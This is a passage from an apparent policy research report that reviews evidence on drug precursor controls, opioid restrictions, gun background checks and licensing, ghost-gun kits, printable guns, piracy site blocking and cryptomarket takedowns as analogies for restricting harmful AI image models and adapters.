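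Other restrictions may also have contributed. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* suggests that in West Virginia, the general fall in deliveries of prescription opioids did more than the new OxyContin to shift deaths from prescription drugs to illegal ones. Pharmacies there received large quantities of hydrocodone, another opioid painkiller, so OxyContin mattered less. If this is right, the studies of OxyContin may overstate the effect of that one product, but the shift from legal to illegal supply still followed a restriction.

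Death counts mainly reflect people who already had a habit. A pill that is harder to misuse might also have kept some people from developing a habit, but that benefit would take years to appear in the figures.

### Hydrocodone and the online markets

In 2014 the DEA placed medicines that combine hydrocodone with another painkiller in a stricter legal category, which made them harder to prescribe. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) examined whether trade had shifted to 31 cryptomarkets, anonymous websites where people buy and sell illegal goods. Its data ran from October 2013 to July 2016, including about a year before the change.

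After the change, prescription opioids made up a larger share of trade on the American cryptomarkets, and the increase lasted. The researchers saw no such increase for other types of drug or for sellers in other countries, so a general boom in online drug sales is an unlikely explanation. Buyers later moved towards stronger opioids, particularly oxycodone (the drug in OxyContin) and fentanyl. The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out other causes, The Pharmaceutical Journal reported.

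These results are good evidence that some trade moved online, but we cannot calculate a displacement rate from them without an estimate of how much misuse the new category prevented among people who had been getting hydrocodone from pharmacies. A large rise in a small online market could equal only a tiny fraction of the misuse prevented.

*Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* found that hydrocodone prescriptions for these patients dropped sharply when the drug was rescheduled. Prescriptions for other opioids rose briefly and then fell back, so doctors replaced only part of the missing hydrocodone, and only for a while. Long-term hydrocodone use did not change significantly, so the restriction affected people with short-term prescriptions much more than long-term users. Because these patients had cancer, some of the lost prescriptions may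 have left pain untreated.

### Limits on prescribing

American states and the federal government also passed laws and issued guidelines to change how doctors prescribe opioids. Some of the laws limited how much a patient with short-term pain could receive, or for how long.

*A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* concludes that these measures together probably helped to reduce risky prescribing and to stabilise deaths from prescription opioids by 2011, but may also have contributed to the rise in heroin overdoses that began in 2010. A patient who can no longer get pills from a doctor may buy heroin instead, so a fall in risky prescribing is weak evidence that harm fell, as was the fall in the number of laboratories.

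### Nationwide shortages

Heroin suddenly became scarce across Australia in early 2001. Studies that Dobkin and colleagues cite found that the shortage reduced some harms, at least temporarily. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* describes the benefits as similar to those of the 1995 methamphetamine shortage.

The cause is less clear. Dobkin and colleagues attribute the shortage to the Taliban's suppression of opium poppies in Afghanistan, but that explanation looks weak because Australia got most of its heroin from South-East Asia. The New Republic credits Australian law enforcement, which had the advantage of policing an island. If policing was responsible, the result may be hard to repeat in a country with long land borders, and even harder on the internet.

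Dobkin and colleagues also warn against using such large shocks to predict the effects of ordinary enforcement. A severe shortage affects everyone who uses the drug, including the most addicted. A modest restriction may deter mainly the least addicted, who were doing less harm.

The most recent case is fentanyl. American deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold over 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. Deaths began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026, in *Science*) argues that a major disruption of supply could explain much of the fall. Its co-authors include Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins, who doubt that tougher enforcement has much effect on a mass drug market.

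Traffickers do not publish sales figures, so the team relied on indirect evidence from American and Canadian government data and from discussions on Reddit, a social media site. Mentions of fentanyl shortages on Reddit jumped in mid-2023, roughly when deaths began to fall in both the United States and Canada. Canada has relied more on public health measures, such as supervised places to use drugs, so a change in American policy would not easily explain both declines. Criminal groups in both countries get precursor chemicals from China, and the team suggests that a Chinese crackdown may be the common cause, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

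Critics have proposed other explanations for the drop in fentanyl overdoses. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions services that make drug use safer and the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the war on drugs, points to safer habits among users and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. It accepts that a temporary supply shock may have contributed.

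The parallel with Canada counts against explanations that depend on American policy alone. It does not rule out every other explanation, because Canada also had years of heavy losses among its most vulnerable users and also distributes naloxone. The Reddit posts are harder to explain without a shortage, though people may post about a shortage because they have read about one. A fall in supply probably played a part, but the evidence does not establish how large a part or whether China caused it.

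If Chinese controls did cause the shortage, it may not last. A Brookings (2024) paper on American drug markets says synthetic drugs are especially hard to control, partly because producers can substitute many different chemicals. The paper also criticizes the federal government for making little effort to collect systematic data on drug markets, which helps explain why researchers had to turn to Reddit.

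### Why some effects lasted longer than others

Controls on methamphetamine precursors typically worked for four months to two years, according to Giommoni and colleagues, while some controls on heroin and cocaine worked for much longer. The reviewers think this is because methamphetamine producers can change their method, use a different chemical or move to another country, whereas heroin and cocaine producers have fewer alternatives. The Mexican closure of 2007 does not fit this pattern well, since American methamphetamine use was still lower seven years later.

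The effect of restricting a drug depends as much on the substitutes available to users as on those available to producers. Switching from paracetamol to ibuprofen made people safer, but switching from OxyContin to heroin put them in more danger. Someone who wants a deleted AI model has a better substitute than any drug user, because a copy of a file is identical to the original. A control on models is more likely to succeed if the remaining options are clearly worse, for example if they produce less convincing images.

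The number of suppliers affected the size of the fall more than its length. Closing one company in 1995 could halve hospital admissions because so many producers depended on it. The pharmacy laws put pressure on thousands of small laboratories while the largest producers carried on. But the 1995 shortage did not last, even with few suppliers, because others replaced the lost chemicals within months. Similarly, if a hub that hosts most of the adapters of real people removed them, it could cause a large initial fall that would shrink as other hosts took over.

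Dependence helps explain why restricting OxyContin and restricting paracetamol had such different results. People with an opioid habit had a strong reason to look for a replacement every day, while many people who overdosed on paracetamol were in a short-lived crisis. Making a fake nude creates no physical dependence, so the heroin studies probably overstate how many users would look for another tool. However, looking for another tool online is far easier than looking for another drug.

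The biggest difference between drugs and models may be how long suppliers take to recover. Traffickers who lose a source of chemicals have to find another, agree on a price and arrange transport, which seems to have taken months in 1995. Anyone with a saved copy of a deleted model can upload it again in minutes. A hosted nudify tool is harder to replace because its operator needs servers, a way to take payments and a way to attract customers. The drug studies are therefore a better guide to what happens when a hosted tool closes than when a hub deletes a file.

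## What happened when gun sales were restricted?

Most drug controls try to keep a drug from everyone, but American gun laws allow sales and try to keep guns from particular people. A model hub takes a similar approach when it asks users to identify themselves before a download. Gun studies can therefore show whether checking buyers works, and what happens when a buyer who passes the check can give the gun to someone else.

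### From the factory to private resale

A new gun in the United States usually goes from the maker to a wholesaler and then to a federally licensed shop. The buyer fills in a form, and the dealer sends the details to a national system run by the FBI or, in some states, to a state agency. The check normally takes minutes and looks for felony convictions, convictions for domestic violence, certain court orders and other legal bars. If no answer arrives within three business days, the dealer may complete the sale anyway, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, a study of purchase licences.

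Federal law does not require a background check when a private owner sells a gun. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) cites survey estimates that people get 28% to 43% of guns from someone other than a licensed dealer. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia have extended checks to most private handgun sales. Some states also require buyers to get a licence before they buy from anyone.

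Dealers must also keep records, which lets police trace guns they recover. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, uses the serial number to trace the gun from the maker to the shop and then to the first buyer. The trace often ends there because most states don't require private sellers to keep records.

### Where prisoners got their guns

In 2016 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics interviewed 24,848 state and federal prisoners. About a fifth had carried or possessed a gun during the crime they were imprisoned for. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, report where these prisoners got the guns. The shares for each source add up to slightly more than 100% because some prisoners named several.

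| Source of the gun | Share of armed prisoners |
|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43.2% |
| Family member, friend or other individual | 25.3% |
| Gun shop, pawnshop, flea market or gun show | 10.1% |
| Scene of the crime, including the victim | 6.9% |
| Theft | 6.4% |
| Someone else who brought it to the crime | 4.6% |
| Other or unclear | 5.9% |

Only 8.2% had dealt with a licensed dealer, and most of them remembered a background check, which they had evidently passed. Gun shows, a frequent topic in American political debate, supplied 0.8%.

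The gun industry's trade association regards these figures as proof that shops are not the problem. Keane (2019), in *Inmate Survey*, writes on its behalf that criminals rarely get guns from retailers and that the retail share has dropped by 10 percentage points. But most guns on the street market started out in a licensed shop. The survey asked prisoners about the last time the gun changed hands, so a dealer who sells carelessly to a middleman would not show up in their answers.

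The retail share also varies by crime. Based on Alper and Glaze's figures, among prisoners who had a gun during their offense, roughly 14% of those serving time for homicide got it from a retail source, compared with about 4% of those serving time for robbery. Robbers are more likely to have a criminal record that would make them fail a background check, while some people who kill had no prior record.

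Like other surveys that ask prisoners about their crimes, this one has gaps and may contain false answers. Three in ten eligible prisoners did not take part, and about a tenth of the state prisoners who had been armed gave no usable answer about where they got the gun. Some may have protected a friend by saying they bought it on the street. Even so, these errors would have to be enormous for licensed dealers to have been the main direct source.

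### Checks at the dealer's counter

The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act took effect in February 1994. It made licensed dealers run a background check on handgun buyers and wait five days before handing over the gun. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia already had similar rules, so the act changed practice only in the other 32. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups' rates over the four years before the act and the four years after.

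The study focused on victims aged 21 or over because adult gun homicide trends in the two groups of states had matched closely before the act. Gun homicides of younger people had been rising faster in one group than in the other, so the parallel-trends assumption failed for that age group.

Gun homicides of adults fell by 0.12 per 100,000 people in the 32 states relative to the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.12 to a rise of 0.88, so the study found no evidence of an effect but could not rule out a moderate one in either direction.

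The act did seem to reduce gun suicides among older people. The rate among those aged 55 or over fell by 0.92 per 100,000, or about 6%, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.43. Suicides by other methods rose by 0.38 per 100,000, though this could have been chance. If both estimates are accurate, the displacement rate (D) was about 41%. Total suicides in this age group fell by 0.54 per 100,000, but the interval included zero.

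The wait may have mattered more than the check. Gun suicides among older people fell by 1.03 per 100,000 in the 27 states that gained both, and by 0.17, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the five states where only the checks changed. Five states are too few to be sure that the wait made the difference, but a delay would help in the same way as smaller packs of paracetamol, by making it harder to act during a short crisis. The federal wait expired in 1998, when the instant check replaced it.

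One reason homicide did not also fall is that dealers already had to record each handgun buyer's name before 1994, which may have kept many convicted felons out of the shops. Ludwig and Cook thought the main problem was resale. About 40% of the roughly 10 million gun transfers each year took place outside licensed shops. These transfers were almost entirely unregulated and supplied most of the guns that criminals obtained.

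A check can work on the people it stops without visibly changing a state's homicide rate. An earlier California study had compared people refused a handgun because of a felony conviction with people who bought one despite a felony arrest. Those refused had fewer later arrests for violent crime, but only 3% of the violent-crime arrests in the study were for homicide. Ludwig and Cook applied this difference to the 44,000 people refused in the 32 states in 1996 and estimated that there were eight fewer homicides as a result.

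Comparing states could hide a benefit of the act, because traffickers had been buying guns in states with lax rules and driving them to stricter ones. The act may therefore have reduced the supply of guns in the comparison states too. Philip Cook and Anthony Braga later examined guns traced in Chicago and found that after 1994 fewer came from out-of-state dealers and more came from Illinois. The act apparently disrupted the supply route from other states, and buyers or traffickers found another within Illinois.

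### Extending checks to private sales

In 1991, California extended background checks to resales and barred people with recent convictions for certain violent misdemeanours from buying guns. *California's comprehensive background check and misdemeanor violence prohibition policies and firearm mortality* (Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues, 2019) compared the state with a synthetic California built from 32 control states and found no net change in gun homicide over the next ten years. Gun suicides fell, but suicides by other means fell by a similar amount.

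Indiana and Tennessee offer a test in the opposite direction because they stopped requiring background checks on private handgun sales. Webster, Crifasi, Rudolph and colleagues (2018), in *Repeal of Comprehensive Background Check Policies and Firearm Homicide and Suicide*, found that gun homicide rates differed from the synthetic controls by 0.7 per 100,000 in Indiana and 0.4 in Tennessee, both within normal variation.

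When those laws took effect, many criminal records were missing from the databases. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* (Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2023) therefore examined laws that took effect between 2013 and 2015. In Colorado, Oregon and Washington, gun homicide rates differed from the synthetic controls by only 0.09 to 0.18 per 100,000. The model fitted Delaware too poorly to be useful.

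Killings are rare enough that random variation could hide a real effect, so Charbonneau and colleagues studied gun robberies and gun assaults, which are more common. They again found no clear change across five states, but the data were still noisy. They estimated that gun robberies rose by 0.5 per 100,000, with an interval from a fall of 9.7 to a rise of 8.4. The average rate was around 30, so the study could have missed a fall of nearly a third.

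Other research has had mixed results. Charbonneau and colleagues cite four studies, each covering many states and years, that associated private-sale background checks with lower homicide rates. Some of that association may come from states that also require licences. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) used a different statistical model and estimated that gun homicide rates after background check laws were 7% higher than they would otherwise have been, with a 95% interval from 7% lower to 23% higher.

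The laws may have failed because people ignored them. If private sellers had started sending buyers for checks, the number of checks should have risen, but recent laws did not reliably produce a rise, according to a separate paper on handgun checks (Castillo-Carniglia, 2019). A private seller who skips the check runs little risk, because nobody else sees the sale. So the null results are good evidence against passing such a law without enforcing it, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if sellers complied.

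Rose Kagawa, who worked on many of these studies, described the general pattern to the gun news site The Trace (2019). She said people who fail a background check have lower arrest rates afterwards, but "at the state level, you're not seeing the impact".

### Licences to buy

With a purchase licence, the buyer has to pass the background check before going to any seller. Buyers typically apply in person at a police station, and some states also require a safety course. A private seller then only has to ask for the licence. The process also deters some people who would buy guns on behalf of others, because lying to a police officer feels riskier than lying to a shop assistant.

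Connecticut began requiring a licence to buy a handgun in 1995, and Missouri repealed its licensing requirement in 2007. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimated how these changes affected gun homicide (summarised in Social Work Today) and gun suicide. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues later re-estimated these effects using synthetic controls and data up to 2017 in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (2020).

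| Outcome | Earlier estimate | McCourt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, gun homicide after the licence | −40% | −27.8% |
| Connecticut, gun suicide after the licence | −15% | −23.2% to −40.5% |
| Missouri, gun homicide after repeal | +25% | +47.3% |
| Missouri, gun suicide after repeal | +16% | +23.5% |
| Missouri, other homicide after repeal | No effect | +18.1% |

In the same analysis, Maryland and Pennsylvania, which extended checks to private handgun sales without a licence, showed no consistent change in deaths.

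The last row of the table shows an 18.1% rise in homicides without guns. A gun licence should have little effect on stabbings, so this rise suggests that something else was making Missouri more violent. The state broadened the right to use force in self-defence in the same year as the repeal, and killings in St Louis rose after the 2014 unrest in nearby Ferguson. If the same factors also raised gun homicides by 18.1%, the repeal would account for a rise of about 25% (1.473 ÷ 1.181). That happens to match the earlier estimate, but the adjustment is crude.

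The Connecticut estimate has a different weakness. The original study's synthetic Connecticut was mostly Rhode Island, a state so small that a few extra killings can noticeably change its rate. The estimated effect shrank when McCourt and colleagues followed Connecticut for longer.

Much of the evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a 2022 review, found 17 studies of gun laws that used this method, and one academic had co-authored seven of them. The results may still be right, but this means few people with different assumptions have tried to reproduce them.

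Evidence from more states points the same way. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared 48 states and found that permit requirements were associated with an 18.3% lower rate of gun homicide. Universal checks without a permit requirement were not associated with a lower rate. States that require permits differ from other states in many ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a change of law in one state. In Missouri, the share of guns recovered by police that had been sold in the state also rose after the repeal, which fits the idea that licences had made it harder for criminals to buy guns locally.

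### How strong reviewers think the evidence is

The research organisation RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of gun policy research in January. The review covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition, and RAND is now more confident that permit laws may reduce both gun homicides and total homicides.

We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that RAND grades the evidence on permits as "limited", one step below the "moderate" grade for background checks. Permits probably have the lower grade, despite their larger estimated effect, because the grades measure how many sound studies agree, and few states have adopted or repealed a permit law recently enough for anyone to study.

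RAND gives its highest grade, "supportive", to the evidence that laws requiring owners to store guns out of children's reach reduce gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people. Children who can't open the gun cabinet usually have no other way to get a gun, so displacement is much less of a problem.

### A few shops supply many crime guns

Checks and licences apply to every buyer. Regulators can also look for the sellers whose guns most often end up in crime. In a 2000 report, ATF found that about 1% of licensed dealers had sold 57% of the crime guns traced to dealers still in business in 1998, while about 86% of dealers had sold none of them.

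These figures don't prove that the 1% were careless, because a shop that sells 10,000 guns a year will have more of them traced than a hobbyist who sells ten, even if both are equally strict. Researchers therefore often look at how quickly guns reach criminals. When police recover a gun within a year of its sale, there is a fair chance that someone bought it for a criminal.

Badger Guns & Ammo, a shop near Milwaukee, had sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered soon after a retail sale. In May 1999, after reports that it was the country's leading seller of crime guns, the shop voluntarily stopped selling small, cheap handguns, often called "Saturday night specials".

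Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and Maria Bulzacchelli (2006) studied what happened after the dealer changed its sales practices. The flow of new guns from the shop to criminals fell by about three quarters, and the number of new crime guns from all dealers across the city fell by 44%.

Other dealers do not seem to have filled the gap. If the shop had supplied 59% of the city's new crime guns, a fall of three quarters there would by itself reduce the total by 44%. The researchers also found no sign that criminals had moved to other shops. This is surprising, because people who bought guns for criminals could have driven to another dealer. Perhaps other shops were further away, asked more questions, or were less familiar.

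The study can't show whether fewer people were shot. It counted guns that police recovered soon after sale, and some criminals probably got older or stolen guns instead.

The improvement also depended on outside pressure. In 2003 Congress began to restrict the release of trace data, which had drawn attention to the shop. A 2012 follow-up study by the same group found that the number of the shop's guns reaching criminals soon after sale roughly tripled. Other things may have changed in those years, but the timing is consistent with the shop becoming less careful when fewer people were watching.

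Pressure on gun dealers has worked better in some cities than in others. In the late 1990s, Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, sent undercover investigators into shops to pose as buyers who were obviously breaking the law, and then sued the dealers who sold to them. Webster and colleagues found that the flow of new guns to criminals fell by 46% in Chicago. The results were less clear in Detroit, and there was no significant change in Gary.

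### Guns that cross state lines

A state can control only its own gun shops, and guns are easy to carry across state lines by car. Brian Knight's *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (2013) used ATF traces to compare where dealers first sold crime guns with where police recovered them. Guns tended to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones. They also moved more between nearby states than distant ones, so distance still mattered to traffickers. Knight found that criminals were more likely to have guns in states whose neighbours had weak laws.

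Traces show the direction of the trade but not the displacement rate. Police don't trace every gun, and nobody knows how many criminals in a strict state went without a gun. We would also expect some of this flow if strict laws worked, because local shops would then supply a smaller share of crime guns.

The effect of Virginia's law is hard to judge for the same reason. In 1993 the state limited buyers to one handgun a month, to stop traffickers from buying in bulk. Douglas Weil and Rebecca Knox (1996) studied guns bought in the south-eastern states and later found in the north-east. Virginia was the source of 35% of those bought before the law and 16% of those bought after it. The limit made Virginia a less popular place to buy, but the state's share would have fallen whether traffickers gave up or bought in Georgia instead.

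Neighbouring states' laws seem to matter more for homicide than for suicide. *State firearm laws and interstate firearm deaths from homicide and suicide* (Kaufman, Morrison and colleagues, 2018) compared counties across the country. Gun homicide rates varied with the laws of both a county's own state and nearby states. Strict laws in a county's own state were associated with fewer gun suicides, regardless of nearby states' laws. A trafficker will drive 200 miles for a profit, but someone in a crisis is much less likely to. The comparison covers only a few years and can't establish cause, but the pattern is what the idea of an effective price would predict.

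### Kits for home-assembled guns

People can also avoid a check by buying parts that do not yet legally count as a gun. Companies sold kits of nearly finished parts that buyers could complete at home with ordinary tools. These guns, often called ghost guns, had no serial numbers. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, explains that sellers argued that California's rules applied only to complete guns or completed frames and receivers, the main parts that hold a gun's mechanism. Buyers could therefore skip the check, the sale record and the proof of age.

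The trade grew quickly. Police sent ATF about 1,600 suspected ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of the rise may be due to officers learning to recognise and report these guns, but a twelvefold increase in four years is too large for that to explain all of it.

Under an ATF rule that took effect in August 2022, kits that buyers can readily turn into working guns counted as firearms, as did some unfinished frames and receivers. Commercial sellers then needed a licence and had to add serial numbers and run background checks. Makers and gun owners sued. A Texas judge struck the rule down in 2023, but the Supreme Court kept it in force during the appeal.

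The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Writing for the majority, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which someone could assemble in about 21 minutes. Federal law already covered weapons that people could readily convert to fire, and the Court held that at least some kits met that description. It did not decide how unfinished a kit must be to fall outside the law.

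The number of suspected ghost guns that police recovered and traced kept rising after the rule, but more slowly. It rose by about a third in 2022, to nearly 26,000, and by 7% in 2023, to about 27,500. The Justice Department told the Court that the numbers had levelled off or fallen in New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore.

It is hard to say how much of this the federal rule caused. Police were still recovering guns built from kits bought before August 2022, so recoveries would lag behind sales. New York, California and Maryland had their own restrictions. Several cities also sued Polymer80, the dominant kit maker, which closed in 2024. Its closure may have had as much effect as the rule. The California Department of Justice (2026) lists ghost gun reform among the causes of the state's record fall in gun homicides, but gun homicides were falling nationwide at the time.

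We also don't know what would-be kit buyers did instead. Some probably bought ordinary guns on the street, and some may have printed their own from files. Both are harder than using a kit, and the kits were attractive because they were so easy.

### Checking buyers and watching sellers

A gate on a model download is weaker than a gun dealer's check because one person who passes it can copy the file for any number of others, as happened when LLaMA leaked. Someone who buys guns for criminals must make a new purchase for each gun, and each purchase leaves a named record. Gating makes more sense for hosted inference, where users have no file to pass on.

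Rules for individuals who pass models on would be hard to enforce, as checks on private gun sales have been. Sending an adapter to a friend is even harder to detect than selling a pistol in a car park. Licences seem to have worked better partly because sellers could simply ask to see one, but someone sharing a file for free has little reason to ask.

The Milwaukee shop is a more encouraging precedent. When one seller accounts for much of the harm because it is less careful than the others, changing its behaviour can reduce the supply without every competitor having to act. Hugging Face was similarly careless when it failed to search its own file names for pornographic models of celebrities. Whether a clean-up would keep users away from such models depends on what other hosts do. Criminals in Milwaukee would have had to find another shop willing to sell to the people who bought guns for them,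 but a single equally careless host could serve all the users who left Hugging Face.

The history of gun kits also suggests how suppliers might respond to a rule that covers only finished products. A host that bans models of real people could still offer a general image model, a tool for training adapters and a guide to collecting photographs, which together would let a user make the banned model at home. Under the ATF rule, whether a kit counted as a gun depended on how readily a buyer could complete it. A host could apply the same test to a set of tools, though the result would change whenever the training software became easier to use.

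## What happens when the restricted thing is a file or a website?

Drugs and guns are physical goods, so someone who sells one no longer has it, and a supplier who loses a shipment must pay to replace it. Someone who shares an adapter keeps it and can share it a million more times at almost no cost. Deleting 99 of the 100 copies of an adapter therefore wouldn't cause the severe shortage that seizing 99% of a country's cocaine would, because the last copy could supply everyone who knew where to find it.

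Hosts are also unlikely to delete every copy. Suppose each host with a copy has a 90% chance of finding and deleting it, independently of the others. With ten hosts, the chance that all of them delete their copies is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50 hosts, it is about 0.5%. These figures ignore copies on private computers.

Deleting adapters also does not raise their price. People who give them away have no stock to replace and often risk little more than a closed account, so later copies remain free.

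But besides any money they pay, users still have to find a working copy, decide whether to trust it and get it to run. Deciding whether to trust it is the easiest of these if the original host published the file's hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the contents. Users can calculate the hash of a copy from an unknown site, and if it matches the published one, the copy is almost certainly identical to the original. Finding the copy and getting it to run can take much longer.

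### Old models lose value

A saved model works as well as it did when it was released, but its owner may no longer want it. Few people would now choose GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, when they could download something far better. Control over new releases can therefore matter even when old copies persist, because a developer that keeps its next model private leaves misusers with only the models they saved.

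The ageing of old copies limits misuse that depends on recent abilities much more than misuse that existing models already do well. Someone who uses a model to break into computers is competing with defenders who have newer models, so an old copy becomes less useful each year. But a fake nude of a classmate only has to be good enough to humiliate her, and image models that people already have can make one. Users can also improve an old model with new adapters and better software.

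### Printable guns

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot, 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days, the US State Department ordered the group to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them amounted to exporting weapons without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies spread to The Pirate Bay and other sites.

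Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. The courts refused to suspend the order, but in 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. Wilson began selling the files directly to American customers instead. In 2021 an appeals court let control over such files pass to the Commerce Department, whose rules required a licence before anyone posted ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. Throughout these eight years, anyone could find a copy of the Liberator on another site.

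The number of copies is a poor guide to how often criminals used them. A Liberator has to be reloaded after every shot, and Americans who wanted a gun for a crime had better options. Police seizures of printed guns rose only after hobbyists had published much better designs and printers had become cheaper. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for tighter gun laws, collected figures from 20 American cities, where police recovered about 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. Part of that increase may be because officers became better at recognising them. The 2024 figure is still small compared with the roughly 27,500 suspected ghost guns of all kinds that police recovered and traced in 2023, though the two counts cover different places.

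The Liberator became outdated, but that did not help the authorities, because hobbyists could design its successors at home. Large AI models are different because training one from scratch is expensive. Few organisations can produce the next generation, so a government or a hub has fewer to persuade. Adapters are more like gun designs, since one person can make a new one in an evening.

Recent efforts to restrict 3D-printed guns have targeted the websites that host designs and the printers themselves. In 2025 Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg pressed Thingiverse, a large library of printable designs, to keep gun files off its site, and the company agreed to scan uploads automatically. Bragg also asked the manufacturer Creality to build gun-detection software into its printers. In January 2026 New York governor Kathy Hochul proposed requiring 3D printers sold in the state to include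 technology that blocks the printing of guns.

Scanning at Thingiverse has the same weakness as the 2013 order, because other sites can host the files. A rule on printers is more promising in one way, since nobody can copy a printer for free. But it would not cover printers people already own, and a skilled owner can often replace the software that runs the printer.

### Blocking pirate sites

Researchers have better data on film piracy, where they can track the same people before and after a control. British courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The blocks did not remove any films from the internet, and a determined user could get round them with a VPN, a service that makes a computer appear to be in another country.

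*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used records of the websites that a large panel of British internet users visited. Because the blocks applied to nearly everyone, the researchers compared the most and least exposed, as in the OxyContin studies. The most exposed were heavy users of the blocked sites, and the least exposed were people who had seldom or never visited them. The comparison covered roughly three months before and three months after each block.

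| Block | Paid legal streaming by affected users | Visits to other piracy sites |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | No lasting change | Rose |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Up 8% | Fell for some types of site |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Up 7% to 12% | Fell |

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone mostly led people to pirate films in other ways. Its heavy users went to other torrent sites, which help people download films from one another, and some turned to VPNs. When the courts blocked many sites at once, fewer users already knew another one they trusted, so a paid service looked easier than finding a new pirate site, learning to use it and risking malicious software.

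Fear of the law could also explain why people gave up, since 19 blocks look more serious than one. In 2013, however, visits fell at cyberlockers, which store whole films, but not at the torrent sites that remained open. Danaher and colleagues think this makes fear a less likely explanation, because frightened people should have avoided torrent sites too. The blocks made films on cyberlockers harder to find, since several of the blocked sites had listed links to them.

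These increases were small in absolute terms. Affected users averaged 2.37 visits a month to paid streaming sites after the 2014 blocks, so an increase of 7% to 12% meant about one extra visit every four to six months. The larger set of blocks in 2014 had about the same effect on legal viewing as the 19 blocks in 2013. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier report on the 2014 blocks, Smith suggests that additional blocks may have less effect because the remaining pirates are more scattered or less willing to pay.

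Smith reported that total piracy fell by 22% among affected users. In the later paper, the researchers are more cautious and decline to estimate the size of the fall among heavy users of the blocked sites. These users had already begun to visit other piracy sites less before November 2014, so the method probably exaggerates the fall.

They also could not tell whether the effects lasted beyond three months. Their research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, though they say the association had no control over the work. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a study by other researchers in which blocking reduced internet traffic but did not necessarily increase use of paid video services. In 2024, Danaher and three co-authors again reported a rise in legal viewing, according to TorrentFreak's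 *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

The change in piracy is more relevant to AI models than the change in legal viewing. A frustrated film pirate can subscribe to Netflix, which offers much the same thing. Someone who wants a sexual deepfake of a real person has no lawful substitute, so they may search longer before giving up.

Danaher and colleagues also distinguish between removing a film and removing links to it. When US authorities closed Megaupload in 2012, more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material went offline, and two studies found that legal sales of big films rose. The closure of Kino.to, a popular German site that only listed links, had no such effect, and new link sites soon replaced it. Hiding a model from a hub's search results is like closing Kino.to, while deleting the file is closer to closing Megaupload. But Megaupload's collection was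 hard to replace because it was so large. Several thousand adapters fit on one ordinary hard drive, so Civitai's users could save many of them.

### Closing drug markets and damaging trust

Online drug markets sell physical goods, but each market is a website that can be shut down overnight. In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several of these markets in Operation Onymous, including Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra. Two large rivals, Agora and Evolution, stayed open.

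Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed all five markets from January 2014 to March 2015 and counted customer reviews as a rough measure of sales. Sales fell for about nine weeks, even at Agora and Evolution, which the police had not touched. This looks like diffusion of benefits, with buyers and dealers becoming nervous about every market. Sales then recovered and soon reached about twice their pre-operation level. The markets had been growing quickly beforehand, so the later increase does not show that the operation raised sales.

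Few dealers from the closed markets openly moved to the surviving ones. Four weeks after the closures, the researchers could find only 6% of the dealers who had sold solely on closed markets. After twelve weeks, they could find 8%. Among dealers who had sold only on Agora or Evolution, 81% were still active after twelve weeks. Many of the missing dealers may have returned under new names, gone to smaller markets or sold in person, so we cannot assume they all quit.

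Prices did not rise, although the "risks and prices" theory predicts that they would. Perhaps the remaining dealers did not feel at greater risk, or did not want to lose customers. The data had large gaps because the program that collected them often failed to capture whole markets, so the researchers relied on broad trends and did not run significance tests.

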